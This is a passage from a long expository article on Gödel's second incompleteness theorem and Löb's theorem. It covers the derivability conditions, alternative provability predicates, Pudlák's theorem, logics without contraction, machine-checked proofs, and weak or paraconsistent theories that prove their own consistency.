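| 8 | □G → A | Lines 7 and 1 |
| 9 | G | Line 8 and the fixed point |
| 10 | □G | Line 9 and D1 |
| 11 | A | Lines 8 and 10 |

The second incompleteness theorem is the case where A is 0 = 1. The hypothesis then amounts to Con(T), so if T proves Con(T), then by line 11 T also proves 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore does not prove Con(T).

Löb's theorem also answered Leon Henkin's question of whether T proves a sentence H that is provably equivalent to □H, and so in effect states its own provability. T proves H because it proves □H → H.

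A similar derivation inside T gives the formalised version of Löb's theorem, T ⊢ □(□A → A) → □A. When A is 0 = 1, this amounts to "if T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T)". The difference between the plain theorem, which is a fact about T, and the formalised one, which T proves, matters when the logic changes.

The proof assumes only D1, D2 and D3 about the provability predicate. So if a consistent theory with ordinary logic and fixed points proves the consistency statement built from some predicate, that predicate violates at least one of these conditions.

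### Predicates that make consistency provable

In the simplest example, due to Mostowski, the predicate holds of x if some number codes a proof of x and does not code a proof of 0 = 1. By pure logic, the predicate does not hold of 0 = 1, so T proves the corresponding consistency statement. If T is consistent, the predicate is still true of exactly the theorems of T.

Cheng reports that Mostowski's predicate satisfies D1 and D3, so D2 must fail. The sentences 0 = 2 and 0 = 1 give an example. T refutes 0 = 2, so it proves "if 0 = 2, then 0 = 1". If D2 held, T could then prove that if the predicate holds of 0 = 2, it also holds of 0 = 1. T proves that the predicate does not hold of 0 = 1, so T would also prove that it does not hold of 0 = 2. If a proof counts as proving only its last line, Mostowski's predicate agrees with the ordinary one on 0 = 2, so T would have proved that 0 = 2 has no ordinary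 proof. That is equivalent to Con(T), which T cannot prove.

Rosser's predicate holds of x when x has a proof and no proof of the negation of x has a smaller code. T has a proof that 0 ≠ 1, with some code n. If T is consistent, no number up to n codes a proof of 0 = 1, and T can prove this case by case. T therefore proves that any proof of 0 = 1 has a larger code than some proof of 0 ≠ 1, and so that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense.

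Rosser's predicate always violates at least one of D2 and D3, and the order of the proofs determines which. David Guaspari and Robert Solovay found an ordering for which both fail, and Toshiyasu Arai constructed one Rosser predicate that satisfies D2 and another that satisfies D3.

In 1960 Feferman changed the description of the axioms and kept the definition of a proof. Under his description, a sentence counts as an axiom only if it is an axiom of PA and the PA axioms with codes up to and including its own are jointly consistent. PA proves that no contradiction follows from the axioms described this way. Any proof uses only finitely many of them, so one has the largest code. By the description, the PA axioms up to and including that one are consistent, so the proof cannot end in a contradiction.

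If PA is consistent, this description picks out exactly the usual axioms. For each axiom, PA can prove that the axiom meets the description, because PA can prove the consistency of any given finite set of its axioms. But PA cannot prove the general statement that all of its axioms meet the description, because it could then prove Con(PA).

Feferman's predicate satisfies D1 and D2, so D3 must fail. With the ordinary description of the axioms, a program can check whether a sentence is an axiom. The new description adds a Π₁ claim about all possible proofs from the axioms up to that sentence. Confirming that something is a proof is then no longer a finite computation, so the usual argument for D3 doesn't apply.

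Feferman also proved that if T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, T cannot prove the consistency statement built from any Σ₁ description of its axioms. Taishi Kurahashi found a Σ₂ description for which D3 fails but the consistency statement is still unprovable, so neither a Σ₁ description nor D3 is necessary for unprovability.

A description can be natural without being Σ₁. *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (Pakhomov, 2019) gives an example from Karl-Georg Niebergall. Let T₁ be PA with uniform reflection for PA, and let T₂ be PA with all true Π₁ sentences. Niebergall's theory consists of the sentences that both theories prove. It is inconsistent only if both T₁ and T₂ are, so its natural consistency statement is "T₁ or T₂ is consistent". T₂ proves that T₁ is consistent, because this is a true Π₁ sentence. T₁ proves that T₂ is consistent, because a contradiction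 in T₂ would mean that PA refutes a true Π₁ sentence, which reflection rules out. Both therefore prove the consistency statement, so Niebergall's theory proves it too. This does not conflict with the second incompleteness theorem, because no program can list the axioms of Niebergall's theory.

### Whether these sentences express consistency

One way to judge such a sentence is to apply the same construction to an inconsistent theory. The ordinary consistency statement then becomes false, as it should. Mostowski's sentence stays true because it holds by definition. Feferman's stays true because his description then leaves out the axioms from the first inconsistency onwards. Rosser's stays true if the first proof of 0 ≠ 1 comes before the first proof of 0 = 1. A proof of any of these last three sentences therefore does not give the assurance of consistency that Hilbert wanted.

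Feferman's sentence is still informative about a different kind of reasoner, one who accepts the axioms of PA in order but stops before the first one that would make the list inconsistent. This reasoner can prove that the accepted axioms are consistent, but cannot prove that they include all of PA.

The test rules out these three examples, but it does not define which formulas express consistency. Beklemishev and Shamkanov (2018) point out in *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics* that there is no easy way to specify these formulas. The theorem for Σ₁ descriptions avoids the problem by covering a broad class of formulas, including some that probably do not express consistency.

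The wording of the consistency statement matters too, even when the predicate stays the same. There are three common versions:

- No sentence is provable together with its negation.
- 0 = 1 is not provable.
- Some sentence is not provable.

The first version implies the second and the second implies the third, but for some provability predicates T cannot prove the reverse implications. Gödel used the third version in 1931. The conditions of Hilbert and Bernays are enough to make the first version unprovable, but not the second. Kurahashi constructed Rosser predicates that satisfy these conditions, and T proves the second version for every Rosser predicate. D1, D2 and D3 together make the second version unprovable, and therefore also the first, but Kurahashi found a predicate that satisfies all three and for which T proves the third version.

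Franco Montagna gave two conditions that make the third version also unprovable. T must prove that all logical axioms are provable, and it must prove D2 as one general statement about all sentences. The ordinary D2 requires only a separate proof for each pair of sentences, which is weaker because T may prove every case without proving the general statement.

Whether a theory can prove its own consistency can also depend on how sentences are coded as numbers. Balthasar Grabmayr proved that the second theorem holds for every "acceptable" numbering, provided that the provability predicate satisfies the derivability conditions for that numbering. He also constructed deviant numberings for which the consistency statement becomes provable.

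Some unusual notions of provability still leave consistency unprovable. Sy-David Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann defined a "slow" provability for PA. Its consistency statement is weaker than Con(PA), but PA still cannot prove it.

The first incompleteness theorem avoids these questions because it states only that some sentence is undecided. Its proof may use any predicate that yields such a sentence, whatever the sentence means. Rosser's predicate works because if T refutes A, then T also refutes □A. Together with D1, this property strengthens the first theorem by making the fixed point of "not provable" undecidable in any consistent T. But it also makes the second theorem fail for Rosser's predicate, because T refutes 0 = 1 and therefore refutes □(0 = 1), which proves consistency as expressed with that predicate.

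### Pudlák's theorem

Pavel Pudlák proved in 1985 that no consistent, effectively axiomatized theory T interprets Q together with Con(T). This is stronger than saying that T does not prove Con(T), because T need not be a theory of numbers and the result holds for any translation of arithmetic into T's language, even one that translates "number" as a very narrow property.

This is difficult to prove because Q is too weak to establish the derivability conditions. Pudlák's solution, as Pakhomov describes it, was to show that if T violated the theorem, the second incompleteness theorem would also fail for another theory that T interprets and for which the derivability conditions hold.

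The other theory comes from restricting attention to a suitable class of numbers, called a cut. A cut contains 0, the successor of each of its members, and every number below a member. PA proves by induction that a cut contains all numbers, but Q cannot. However, Q can define cuts on which it proves many laws of addition and multiplication that it cannot prove for all numbers.

Suppose that T interprets Q together with Con(T). The argument then has four steps:

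1. On a suitable cut, the axioms of a stronger, finitely axiomatized arithmetic hold. Con(T) also still holds there, because if no number codes a contradiction in T, no number in the cut does. T therefore interprets a theory U, which consists of the stronger arithmetic and Con(T).
2. U can prove that any contradiction in U would translate into a contradiction in T.
3. Since Con(T) is an axiom of U, U proves Con(U).
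4. U is strong enough for the derivability conditions, so by the second incompleteness theorem U is inconsistent. T interprets U, so T is inconsistent too.

It follows that Q cannot prove its own consistency. A. Bezboruah and John Shepherdson had already proved this in 1976, but Cheng notes that their proof depends on details of the coding and does not extend easily to stronger theories.

The method requires that every number have a successor, because cuts are useless otherwise. Dan Willard's systems and Pakhomov's weak set theory prove their own consistency. Pudlák's theorem does not apply to them because they cannot prove that every number has a successor.

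Adding Con(T) to Q as an axiom gives a theory strictly stronger than T. This theory interprets T, because a consistent theory has a model and arithmetic can describe one, but by Pudlák's theorem T does not interpret it. Adding the negation of Con(T) to T does not make T stronger in this sense, since Feferman proved that T interprets the resulting theory if T is a consistent, effectively axiomatized extension of Q.

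Interpretability makes it possible to compare PA with the theory that Gentzen used to prove PA consistent. Gentzen's theory does not contain PA, because it lacks ordinary induction for some formulas. But it contains Q and proves Con(PA), so it interprets PA. By Pudlák's theorem, PA does not interpret Gentzen's theory, so Gentzen's theory is stronger.

In Albert Visser's version of the second theorem, if a consistent theory U interprets R and a predicate satisfies D1, D2 and D3 in U, then U does not prove that the predicate fails to hold of 0 = 1. The predicate need not have anything to do with proofs, and U need not be effectively axiomatized. The theorem therefore applies to true arithmetic, which is complete and so proves that every such predicate holds of 0 = 1.

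This version still assumes a standard way of coding sentences. Removing that assumption requires characterising the consistency statement by its logical role instead of its construction. Visser did this for finitely axiomatized theories that can code finite sequences of their own objects. For such theories, the characterisation determines the consistency statement uniquely, up to equivalence provable in a weak arithmetic with exponentiation. Cheng's 2020 survey describes the case of infinitely many axioms, which includes PA, as a big open problem.

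### Using an assumption twice

The proof of Löb's theorem also depends on the logic. The derivation of line 7 uses the assumption □G twice, in line 5 to get □□G → □A and in line 6 to get □□G. The rule that permits this is contraction, by which whatever follows from two copies of an assumption also follows from one. Classical and intuitionistic logic both have this rule, but linear logic, which treats assumptions as resources that a proof uses up, restricts it. Roberts found the same dependence on copying in Lawvere's theorem.

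Beklemishev and Shamkanov stated the second theorem with almost no assumptions about logic. Their setting consists of a collection of sentences and a relation x ≤ y, which means that y follows from x. There is a provable sentence ⊤ and a contradictory sentence ⊥, but there need not be any connectives such as "not", "and" or "if". Because negation may be missing, refutability has its own symbol. □x means that x is provable, and ⊠x means that x is refutable, so that ⊥ follows from it. The conditions are:

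- C1: If x ≤ y, then □x ≤ □y and ⊠y ≤ ⊠x.
- C2: ⊤ ≤ ⊠⊥.
- C3: If x ≤ □y and x ≤ ⊠y, then x ≤ ⊠⊤.
- C4: ⊠x ≤ □⊠x.

The sentence ⊠p means that p is refutable, so ⊠⊤ expresses inconsistency. The theorem assumes a fixed point p that is equivalent to ⊠p, so p in effect states its own refutability. Robert Jeroslow introduced this fixed point in place of Gödel's. The theorem shows that a consistent system cannot refute ⊠⊤. It also proves the formalised version of this result, ⊠⊠⊤ ≤ ⊠⊤.

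Since p was chosen to be equivalent to ⊠p, we have p ≤ ⊠p, and C4 and C1 give p ≤ □p. By C3, it follows that p ≤ ⊠⊤. For the formalised version, applying C1 to this inequality gives ⊠⊠⊤ ≤ ⊠p. Since ⊠p is equivalent to p, and p ≤ ⊠⊤, we get ⊠⊠⊤ ≤ ⊠⊤.

For the plain version, suppose the system refutes ⊠⊤. Then it also refutes p, so p ≤ ⊥. By C1, ⊠⊥ ≤ ⊠p, so ⊠⊥ ≤ ⊥. By C2, ⊤ ≤ ⊠⊥, so ⊤ ≤ ⊥ and the system is inconsistent.

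Beklemishev and Shamkanov also showed that the fixed point is necessary if x ≤ ⊤ for every sentence x, a condition they call C5. C1 then gives ⊠⊤ ≤ ⊠⊠⊤. If the formalised theorem holds, so does the reverse inequality, and ⊠⊤ is equivalent to its own refutability. Under C5, the formalised theorem therefore holds exactly when such a fixed point exists, and all such fixed points are equivalent to ⊠⊤.

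Contraction is used to obtain C3. In a logic with implication, a proof of A and a proof of "if A, then ⊥" can be combined into a proof of ⊥. But if both proofs rely on the same assumption x, the combined proof uses x twice. Contraction and the derivability conditions are together enough to obtain C1 to C4, and the proof needs contraction only for assumptions of the form □A.

To show that the restriction matters, Beklemishev and Shamkanov constructed S, a system of propositional modal logic without contraction in which □ is a basic symbol. S satisfies the derivability conditions and has an operator that supplies a fixed point for every formula in which the variable occurs only inside □. It therefore has all the fixed points the proof needs, and even infinitely many inequivalent sentences that state their own unprovability.

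The formalised second theorem fails in S, because □⊥ does not follow there from □(□⊥ → ⊥). Löb's theorem also fails, because it would require S to prove every sentence equivalent to its own provability, and there is at least one that S does not prove. The plain second theorem still holds, because S does not prove its own consistency statement, □⊥ → ⊥. Beklemishev and Shamkanov expected that an extension of S could prove its own consistency, but did not confirm it.

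They also described a variant of S that allows certain infinite proofs. In this variant, Löb's theorem holds in its plain form, so the plain second theorem does too. The formalised second theorem still fails, so even Löb's theorem does not guarantee it in a logic without contraction.

Beklemishev and Shamkanov acknowledge that S is a toy example, since it contains no arithmetic. Shamkanov had also studied a version of PA without general contraction, but contraction still holds there for sentences of the form □A, so the second theorem applies. Beklemishev and Shamkanov knew of no convincing mathematical theory that avoids the second theorem by weakening the logic.

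A system that omits contraction as a rule may still prove it from its axioms, as can happen in set theory. Russell's paradox also uses an assumption twice, and Vyacheslav Grishin showed that without contraction one can consistently assume that every property defines a set. But adding the axiom that sets with the same members are equal makes contraction provable.

### What machine-checked proofs require

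A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof, so it reveals assumptions that an informal proof may leave out. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) describes the first machine-checked proof of the second theorem, which Lawrence Paulson carried out in the proof assistant Isabelle. He found gaps and errors in the literature along the way. Paulson formalised a theory of finite sets instead of arithmetic, and his version of the second theorem assumed that everything provable in the theory was true.

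The second theorem does not need that assumption. In *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, Popescu and Traytel (2021) reworked the proof so that it assumes only consistency and does not mention truth or models.

Popescu and Traytel also distinguished a basic theory, strong enough to reason about proofs, from the theory T whose proofs it reasons about, which may be stronger. Most presentations treat the two as one. D1 then becomes "if T proves A, then the basic theory proves □A", and the requirement to contain enough arithmetic applies to the basic theory. They found that constructing fixed points requires very little, while Rosser's version of the first theorem requires much more, including an ordering of the numbers, because it assumes consistency instead of ω-consistency.

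Saitou and Noguchi checked abstract proofs of the theorems in the proof assistant Lean, so the theorems can be compared directly. The table lists what each proof assumes beyond consistency and the relevant fixed point. J is Jeroslow's fixed point, a sentence provably equivalent to the statement that J is refutable.

| Conclusion | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| T does not prove Gödel's sentence | D1 |
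| T does not refute Gödel's sentence | D1, and T proves □A only if it proves A |
| T neither proves nor refutes Rosser's sentence | D1, and T refutes □A whenever it refutes A |
| Löb's theorem; T does not prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable | D1, D2, D3 |
| T does not prove that no sentence is both provable and refutable | If T refutes A, it proves that A is refutable; T proves J → □J |

The last row shows that Jeroslow's version does not need D2, but its conclusion is weaker because the consistency statement it shows to be unprovable is the strongest of the three. If T proved that no sentence is both provable and refutable, it would refute J, because J implies both that J is provable and that J is refutable. T would then prove that J is refutable. That statement is equivalent to J, so T would also prove J and would be inconsistent.

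Most of the work was in showing that an actual provability predicate satisfies the conditions. Saitou and Noguchi did this for theories that contain IΣ₁, whereas their proof of the first theorem needs only a weak version of R. To avoid writing out the formal derivations, which would have meant working with a formal system nested inside two others, they proved that the required statements are true in every model of IΣ₁. By the completeness theorem for first-order logic, IΣ₁ therefore proves them. To their knowledge, this is the first complete machine-checked proof of the incompleteness theorems done entirely within arithmetic.

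## Systems that prove their own consistency

Every inconsistent classical theory proves its own consistency, because it proves every statement, while only some consistent theories do. Merely learning that a theory has such a proof therefore cannot make its consistency more likely. If the second incompleteness theorem applies to the theory, as it does to PA, the proof would show that the theory is inconsistent. A theory's proof of its own consistency can give a reason to trust the theory only through its content, for example if the proof uses only a small part of the theory that is less doubtful than the rest.

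Some consistent theories prove their own consistency. Each lacks some arithmetic, has axioms that no program can list, or expresses consistency in a nonstandard way.

### Arithmetic without multiplication

Any effectively axiomatized theory T can be extended to one that asserts its own consistency. The diagonal lemma supplies the axiom to add, a sentence meaning "no contradiction follows from T together with this sentence". If T is Peano arithmetic (PA), the extended theory is inconsistent, because it contains PA and proves its own consistency. The computer scientist Dan Willard looked for theories that remain consistent when such an axiom is added. Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, calls a theory self-justifying if it proves its own consistency and is in fact consistent.

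Willard's theories do not prove that multiplication is total, i.e. that for all x and y there is a z with x · y = z. Q and PA prove this trivially, because their language has a symbol for multiplication and logic assumes that function symbols always have a value. The language Willard used in 2001 has function symbols only for operations whose result never exceeds the largest input, such as subtraction (with 0 in place of negative results) and division rounded down.

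Addition and multiplication become relations defined from these operations. Willard (2013) explains in *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* that, for x and y above 0, "x · y = z" means that z/x = y and (z − 1)/x < y, where division rounds down. If x is 2 and y is 3, only z = 6 qualifies, because 6/2 is 3 and 5/2 gives 2. 7 fails because 7/2 and 6/2 both give 3.

A theory in this language can still prove that multiplication is commutative, in the form "whenever x · y = z, also y · x = z", without having to prove that z exists. One of Willard's systems, IS(PA), has an axiom "if PA proves A, then A" for every Π₁ sentence A, so it proves all the Π₁ theorems of PA in translated form. It also treats addition as total, which is enough to prove that there are infinitely many primes, because there is always a prime between n and 2n. But IS(PA) cannot prove that every number has a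 square, since one can calculate any product from squares by addition, subtraction and halving.

The consistency axiom of IS(PA) covers only semantic tableau proofs. A tableau proof of A starts from the negation of A and breaks sentences into simpler ones, splitting into branches at each "or", until every branch contains some sentence and its negation. It cannot use modus ponens, the rule that infers B from A and "if A, then B". An ordinary, Hilbert-style proof can use this rule, so it can prove a lemma once and use it repeatedly. Both methods prove the same theorems, but tableau proofs can be enormously longer, and a weak theory may be unable to prove that the methods agree. In such a theory, "no tableau proof ends in a contradiction" can be a weaker claim than ordinary consistency.

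A second system, ISREF(PA), also drops the totality of addition. It has a name for each number but cannot prove that every number has a successor. This weakness allows it to prove its own consistency for Hilbert-style proofs. The table shows that these two systems come close to the known limits. Its negative entries apply to theories that prove the usual laws of addition and multiplication, stated as relations.

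| Operations the theory treats as total | Proofs covered by the consistency statement | Can a consistent theory prove the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| None, not even successor | Hilbert-style | Yes, for example ISREF(PA) |
| Successor | Hilbert-style | No (Pudlák and Solovay) |
| Successor and addition | Tableau | Yes, for example IS(PA) |
| Successor and addition | Tableau with "A or not A" as an axiom for every A | No |
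| Successor, addition and multiplication | Tableau | No, for most theories |

The fourth row comes from Willard's *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2020). The tableau method already proves every sentence of the form "A or not A", so making these sentences axioms adds no theorems, but it does shorten proofs. A proof of B can now split into a branch with A and a branch with "not A". A proof of "if A, then B" closes the first branch and a proof of A closes the second, which has the same effect as modus ponens. The consistency axiom then covers these shorter proofs too, and the theory becomes inconsistent. Whether a theory can assert its own consistency therefore depends here on the length of its proofs, not just on which sentences its other axioms prove.

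Willard also explains informally why multiplication matters. Doubling 2 n times gives 2ⁿ⁺¹, which has about n binary digits, while squaring it n times gives 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which has about 2ⁿ binary digits. With multiplication, a short series of steps can therefore prove that a number exists with enough digits to encode those steps. Proofs of the second incompleteness theorem rely on numbers that can encode their own definitions in this way. With addition alone, the number of digits grows no faster than the number of steps, so there are too few digits to encode the steps.

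These systems still use self-reference, because the diagonal lemma produces their consistency axioms, but they are too weak to derive a contradiction from it.

The consistency proof for ISREF(PA) is short and uses structures Mᵢ, each containing only the numbers from 0 to i. Applying the operations to numbers in Mᵢ always gives a number in Mᵢ, so a true Π₁ sentence remains true there if it names no number above i. ISREF(PA) has one consistency axiom for each sentence A: "for every x, if A has a proof that names no number above x − 1, then A holds in the structure Mₓ₋₁". The axiom for 0 = 1 rules out any proof of 0 = 1.

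Suppose one of these axioms is false. Then for some i, a sentence with a proof that names no number above i is false in Mᵢ. Take the smallest such i. Since the sentence is false in Mᵢ, some axiom in its proof is false there too. The ordinary axioms are true Π₁ sentences, so the false one is a consistency axiom. But inside Mᵢ, the number x is at most i, so this axiom can fail only because of a structure Mₓ₋₁ smaller than Mᵢ. That contradicts the choice of i, so all the axioms are true and ISREF(PA) is consistent.

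The argument assumes that PA proves no false Π₁ sentence, which amounts to assuming that PA is consistent. Willard similarly notes that we can confirm the consistency of a related system because we already believe that PA is consistent. The consistency axiom adds nothing to this confidence, since adding an axiom of the same form to PA produces an inconsistent theory that also has an axiom stating its own consistency.

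ISREF(PA) also proves something close to its own soundness. Willard showed that a version of Löb's theorem applies even to theories this weak, so none of them can prove "if A is provable, then A" for every Π₁ sentence A. But ISREF(PA) does prove that if A is provable, then A holds for all numbers except possibly the last two. There are no last two numbers, but ISREF(PA) cannot prove this.

### A set theory with finite models

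Pakhomov considered Willard's theories not completely natural, because the diagonal lemma produces some of their axioms. None of the axioms in his own set theory mentions proofs or consistency. The theory concerns a series of levels. The first level, V₀, is empty, and each later level contains all subsets of the one before, so the first six levels have 0, 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 members. A function V̄ takes each set x to the first level that contains all members of x. The axioms are:

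- Sets with the same members are equal.
- For any set x and any property that a formula can express, the members of x with that property form a set.
- A set y belongs to V̄(x) exactly when y is a subset of V̄(z) for some member z of x.
- The number n exists. (There is one such axiom for each n, and each number is the set of all smaller numbers.)

Any finite selection of these axioms requires numbers only up to some n. The level Vₙ₊₁ satisfies every axiom in the selection because it contains the numbers from 0 to n, contains every subset of each of its members, and is closed under V̄. Since Vₙ₊₁ is finite, every finite part of the theory has a finite model.

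In that model n is the largest number, so it has no successor. A proof that every number has a successor would use only finitely many axioms, and some level Vₙ₊₁ would satisfy all of them but not the conclusion. The theory therefore does not prove that every number has a successor, which Pudlák's theorem requires. It does prove that any particular number, such as 1000, has one.

The consistency proof uses elementary arithmetic (EA), which has addition, multiplication, powers of 2, and induction only for properties whose quantifiers all have explicit bounds. Suppose that p codes a proof of a contradiction in the set theory. The proof uses number axioms only up to some n, and n is smaller than p under any ordinary coding. If EA can construct the finite model Vₙ₊₁, it can show by induction that every line of the proof is true in that model. But the last line is a contradiction, which is false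 in every model, so p does not code such a proof.

The difficulty is the size of the model. The number of members of Vₙ₊₁ is a tower of n twos, so V₅ already has 65,536 members. EA cannot prove that such a tower has a value for every n, so it can prove only that p does not code a contradiction if a tower tall enough for p exists.

The set theory does not have this restriction. Whenever the number n exists there, so does the set V̄(n), which is the level Vₙ and whose number of members is a tower of n − 1 twos. All the numbers of the set theory therefore resemble the numbers of EA for which towers exist. Pakhomov proved that if EA proves a Π₁ sentence for a suitable range of such numbers, the set theory proves it for all its numbers. He proved this first for a version with higher-order logic, where the correspondence is exact. The consistency statement is one of these Π₁ sentences, and the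 set theory proves it even without the fourth group of axioms.

This self-proof is more informative than an axiom of consistency because it explains why no contradiction arises. The same explanation can be given outside the theory, since EA together with the assumption that every tower of twos has a value proves that the set theory is consistent. Anyone who accepts that assumption can therefore trust the set theory. Someone who doubts the set theory should prefer this proof to the self-proof, which uses the axioms in doubt.

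Pakhomov reports Visser's observation that the set theory and R interpret each other, but does not expect R to prove its own consistency under any natural formalization. If Pakhomov is right, two theories can be equally strong, in the sense that each interprets the other, even though only one proves its own consistency.

### Keeping Peano arithmetic

Niebergall's theory consists of the sentences provable both in T₁ (PA with uniform reflection) and in T₂ (PA with all true Π₁ sentences), so it includes all of PA. But no program can list its axioms, and this makes its proof of its own consistency circular as evidence. The proof relies on an axiom of T₂ stating that T₁ is consistent. To recognise this sentence as an axiom, one must already know that T₁ is consistent, which immediately implies that Niebergall's theory is consistent, because everything provable in it is also provable in T₁.

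The logician Sergei Artemov makes a more surprising claim, which is that PA itself proves its own consistency. According to Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, Hilbert understood consistency as an infinite series of statements, one for each derivation D, each saying that D is free of contradictions. A proof of the series consists of an operation that turns any D into a proof of the corresponding statement, and a proof that the operation always works. Artemov calls this a selector proof. For a series F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, it requires a computable function s for which

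PA ⊢ ∀x (s(x) codes a proof of F(x) in PA),

whereas an ordinary proof of the general statement requires PA ⊢ ∀x F(x).

Mathematicians often reason in the first way. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, gives the example of complete induction, which lets one assume that a property holds for all numbers smaller than x when proving it for x. PA has no single sentence that states this for every property. Textbooks instead give a recipe for deriving the principle for any given formula from ordinary induction, which is why logicians say that PA proves complete induction.

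The selector for consistency uses partial definitions of truth. By Tarski's theorem, PA cannot define truth for all arithmetical sentences, but for each n it can define truth for sentences of complexity up to n. Given a derivation, the selector finds a large enough n and produces a proof in PA that every line of the derivation is true by the definition for that n. Since 0 = 1 is not true by that definition, the derivation does not end with 0 = 1. PA can verify that the selector works for every derivation.

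Artemov argues that Con(PA) is a stronger claim than Hilbert meant. PA has nonstandard models, which contain objects besides the ordinary numbers, and in these models "for all x" covers those additional objects too. If PA is consistent, Con(PA) is false in some of these models, but the code of the supposed proof of 0 = 1 is one of the additional objects, so it corresponds to no real derivation. Artemov accepts the second incompleteness theorem but denies that it shows PA cannot prove its own consistency.

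Willard calls Artemov's approach useful but no panacea, because it replaces the single consistency theorem that Hilbert wanted with infinitely many theorems. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, takes no side on what Hilbert's notion was, but shows exactly how much selector proofs establish. A theory T has a selector proof that a theory W is consistent exactly when

T ⊢ Con(T) → Con(W),

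a result that Gadsby credits to Aleksandar Ignjatović. If W is T itself, the condition is "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which every theory proves.

The reason is that a much less informative selector also works. Given x, it checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. If it does not, T can prove that x codes no such proof by repeating the check. If it does, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including that same statement. T can verify that one of these cases holds without determining which. Gadsby notes that this selector lacks the mathematical content that Artemov requires of a consistency proof. But the formal definition of a selector proof does not exclude it, so the existence of a selector proof is no evidence that T is consistent.

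The equivalence also implies that PA has no selector proof that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, because otherwise PA + Con(PA) could prove its own consistency in the ordinary sense. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire had noticed this limit independently. PA does have selector proofs of consistency for some proper extensions of itself, such as PA with the slow consistency statement for PA added as an axiom.

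Artemov's reading has consequences beyond consistency. A Goodstein sequence of natural numbers usually grows enormously before falling to 0. PA proves for each starting number that the sequence reaches 0, but it cannot prove the general statement that every Goodstein sequence does. Gadsby lists this statement among those with selector proofs in PA, so by the standard Artemov applies to consistency, PA would prove it too. One can use "prove" in this way, but logicians would still need a name for the distinction they now draw with the word's ordinary use.

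Artemov separates two tasks to answer the objection that an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency. The first is to give an ordinary mathematical argument for consistency, and the second is to formalize that argument in PA to check that it uses no outside assumptions. He adds that the result is a finite certificate, which one can check instead of trusting infinitely many derivations.

The second task does establish that the argument uses only methods available in PA. But these methods include induction for formulas of every complexity, so the argument gives no reassurance to someone who doubts PA's induction axioms. The certificate is also a proof in PA, and it shows that for every x, PA proves that x codes no contradiction. To conclude that no x codes a contradiction, one must assume that what PA proves in each case is true. PA cannot prove that general step, because it would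 then prove Con(PA).

Some selector proofs give even weaker evidence of consistency. Stage ω in the progression described earlier adds to PA the consistency statements of all the finite stages. Any derivation in stage ω belongs to some finite stage, and the consistency of that stage is an axiom of stage ω. Artemov accepts this as a selector proof that stage ω is consistent, but someone who doubted the consistency of one of the finite stages would learn nothing from it.

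### Arithmetics that tolerate contradictions

The remaining option is to change the logic so that a contradiction no longer implies everything. The important question about such a theory is whether it is trivial, meaning that it proves every sentence. In the 1970s Robert Meyer studied R#, which combines the axioms of PA with relevant logic, where the premise of a provable "if … then" must be relevant to its conclusion. He found a very simple proof that R# does not prove 0 = 1.

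Meyer's proof uses only the distinction between odd and even. It treats an equation as both true and false if its two sides are both odd or both even, and as only false otherwise. Under suitable rules for "if", "and" and "not", all the axioms of R# are true, though some may also be false, and its rules of inference preserve truth. The equation 0 = 1 is only false, so R# does not prove it. Hilbert would have accepted such elementary reasoning, but the proof is carried out outside R#. Meyer had hoped that R# would contain every theorem of PA, in which case the same argument would have shown that PA is consistent. In 1992 he and Harvey Friedman showed that R# lacks some theorems of PA.

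Graham Priest studied arithmetics that contain contradictions. In a simple example, a single object serves as 10 and as every larger number. The equation 10 = 11 is then true, because both sides name the same object, and also false, because 10 and 11 are different numbers. However, 2 + 3 = 5 is only true and 0 = 1 is only false. The theory consists of all sentences that are true in this structure, including those that are also false. Every truth about the natural numbers remains true after such a merger, even if it also becomes false, so the theory contains all of true arithmetic. The structure has only eleven objects, so a program can decide which sentences belong to the theory.

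This theory is complete and effectively axiomatized, and it contains all the axioms of PA. It doesn't contradict the first incompleteness theorem, because it is inconsistent. It also proves that it is not trivial, since "this theory does not prove 0 = 1" is a true arithmetical sentence and therefore a theorem. However, the code of 0 = 1 is larger than 10 in any ordinary coding, so the merger identifies it with the codes of provable sentences, and the theory also proves "this theory proves 0 = 1".

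Such a theory gives up a good deal of ordinary reasoning. In classical logic, B follows from "A or B" and "not A". In Priest's example, "10 = 11 or 0 = 1" and "10 ≠ 11" are both theorems, but 0 = 1 is not, so the inference fails. Proving a statement also no longer rules out its negation, so the theory's proof that it does not prove 0 = 1 gives no assurance that 0 = 1 is unprovable. Better evidence comes from checking the eleven-object structure directly, where 0 and 1 are different objects, so 0 = 1 is false and not also true.

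## What a system can prove about its own limits

Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent, but it can prove the formalised second incompleteness theorem, "if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove Con(PA)".

It follows from the formalised version of Löb's theorem, □(□A → A) → □A. The proof of the ordinary version used a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to □G → A, and it reached □G → □A before using the hypothesis that PA proves □A → A. PA therefore proves □G → □A for every sentence A. Salehi completes the argument inside PA, using the derivability conditions:

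1. Suppose □(□A → A).
2. PA proves □G → □A, and by D1 it also proves □(□G → □A).
3. Chaining the two implications inside the boxes gives □(□G → A).
4. Since □G → A is provably equivalent to G, it follows that □G.
5. □G implies □A, so □A.

When A is a contradiction, written ⊥, the sentence □A → A amounts to Con(PA), and the contrapositive is the conditional we wanted.

### Proofs of unprovability

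As noted at the start, PA cannot prove unconditionally that any particular sentence is unprovable in PA. The same holds for every consistent theory T that has fixed points and meets the derivability conditions, whatever the sentence A:

1. T proves ⊥ → A, because a contradiction implies everything.
2. By D1, T proves □(⊥ → A).
3. By D2, T proves □⊥ → □A.
4. By contraposition, T proves ¬□A → ¬□⊥.

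If T proved ¬□A, it would therefore prove ¬□⊥, which is Con(T), and T would be inconsistent.

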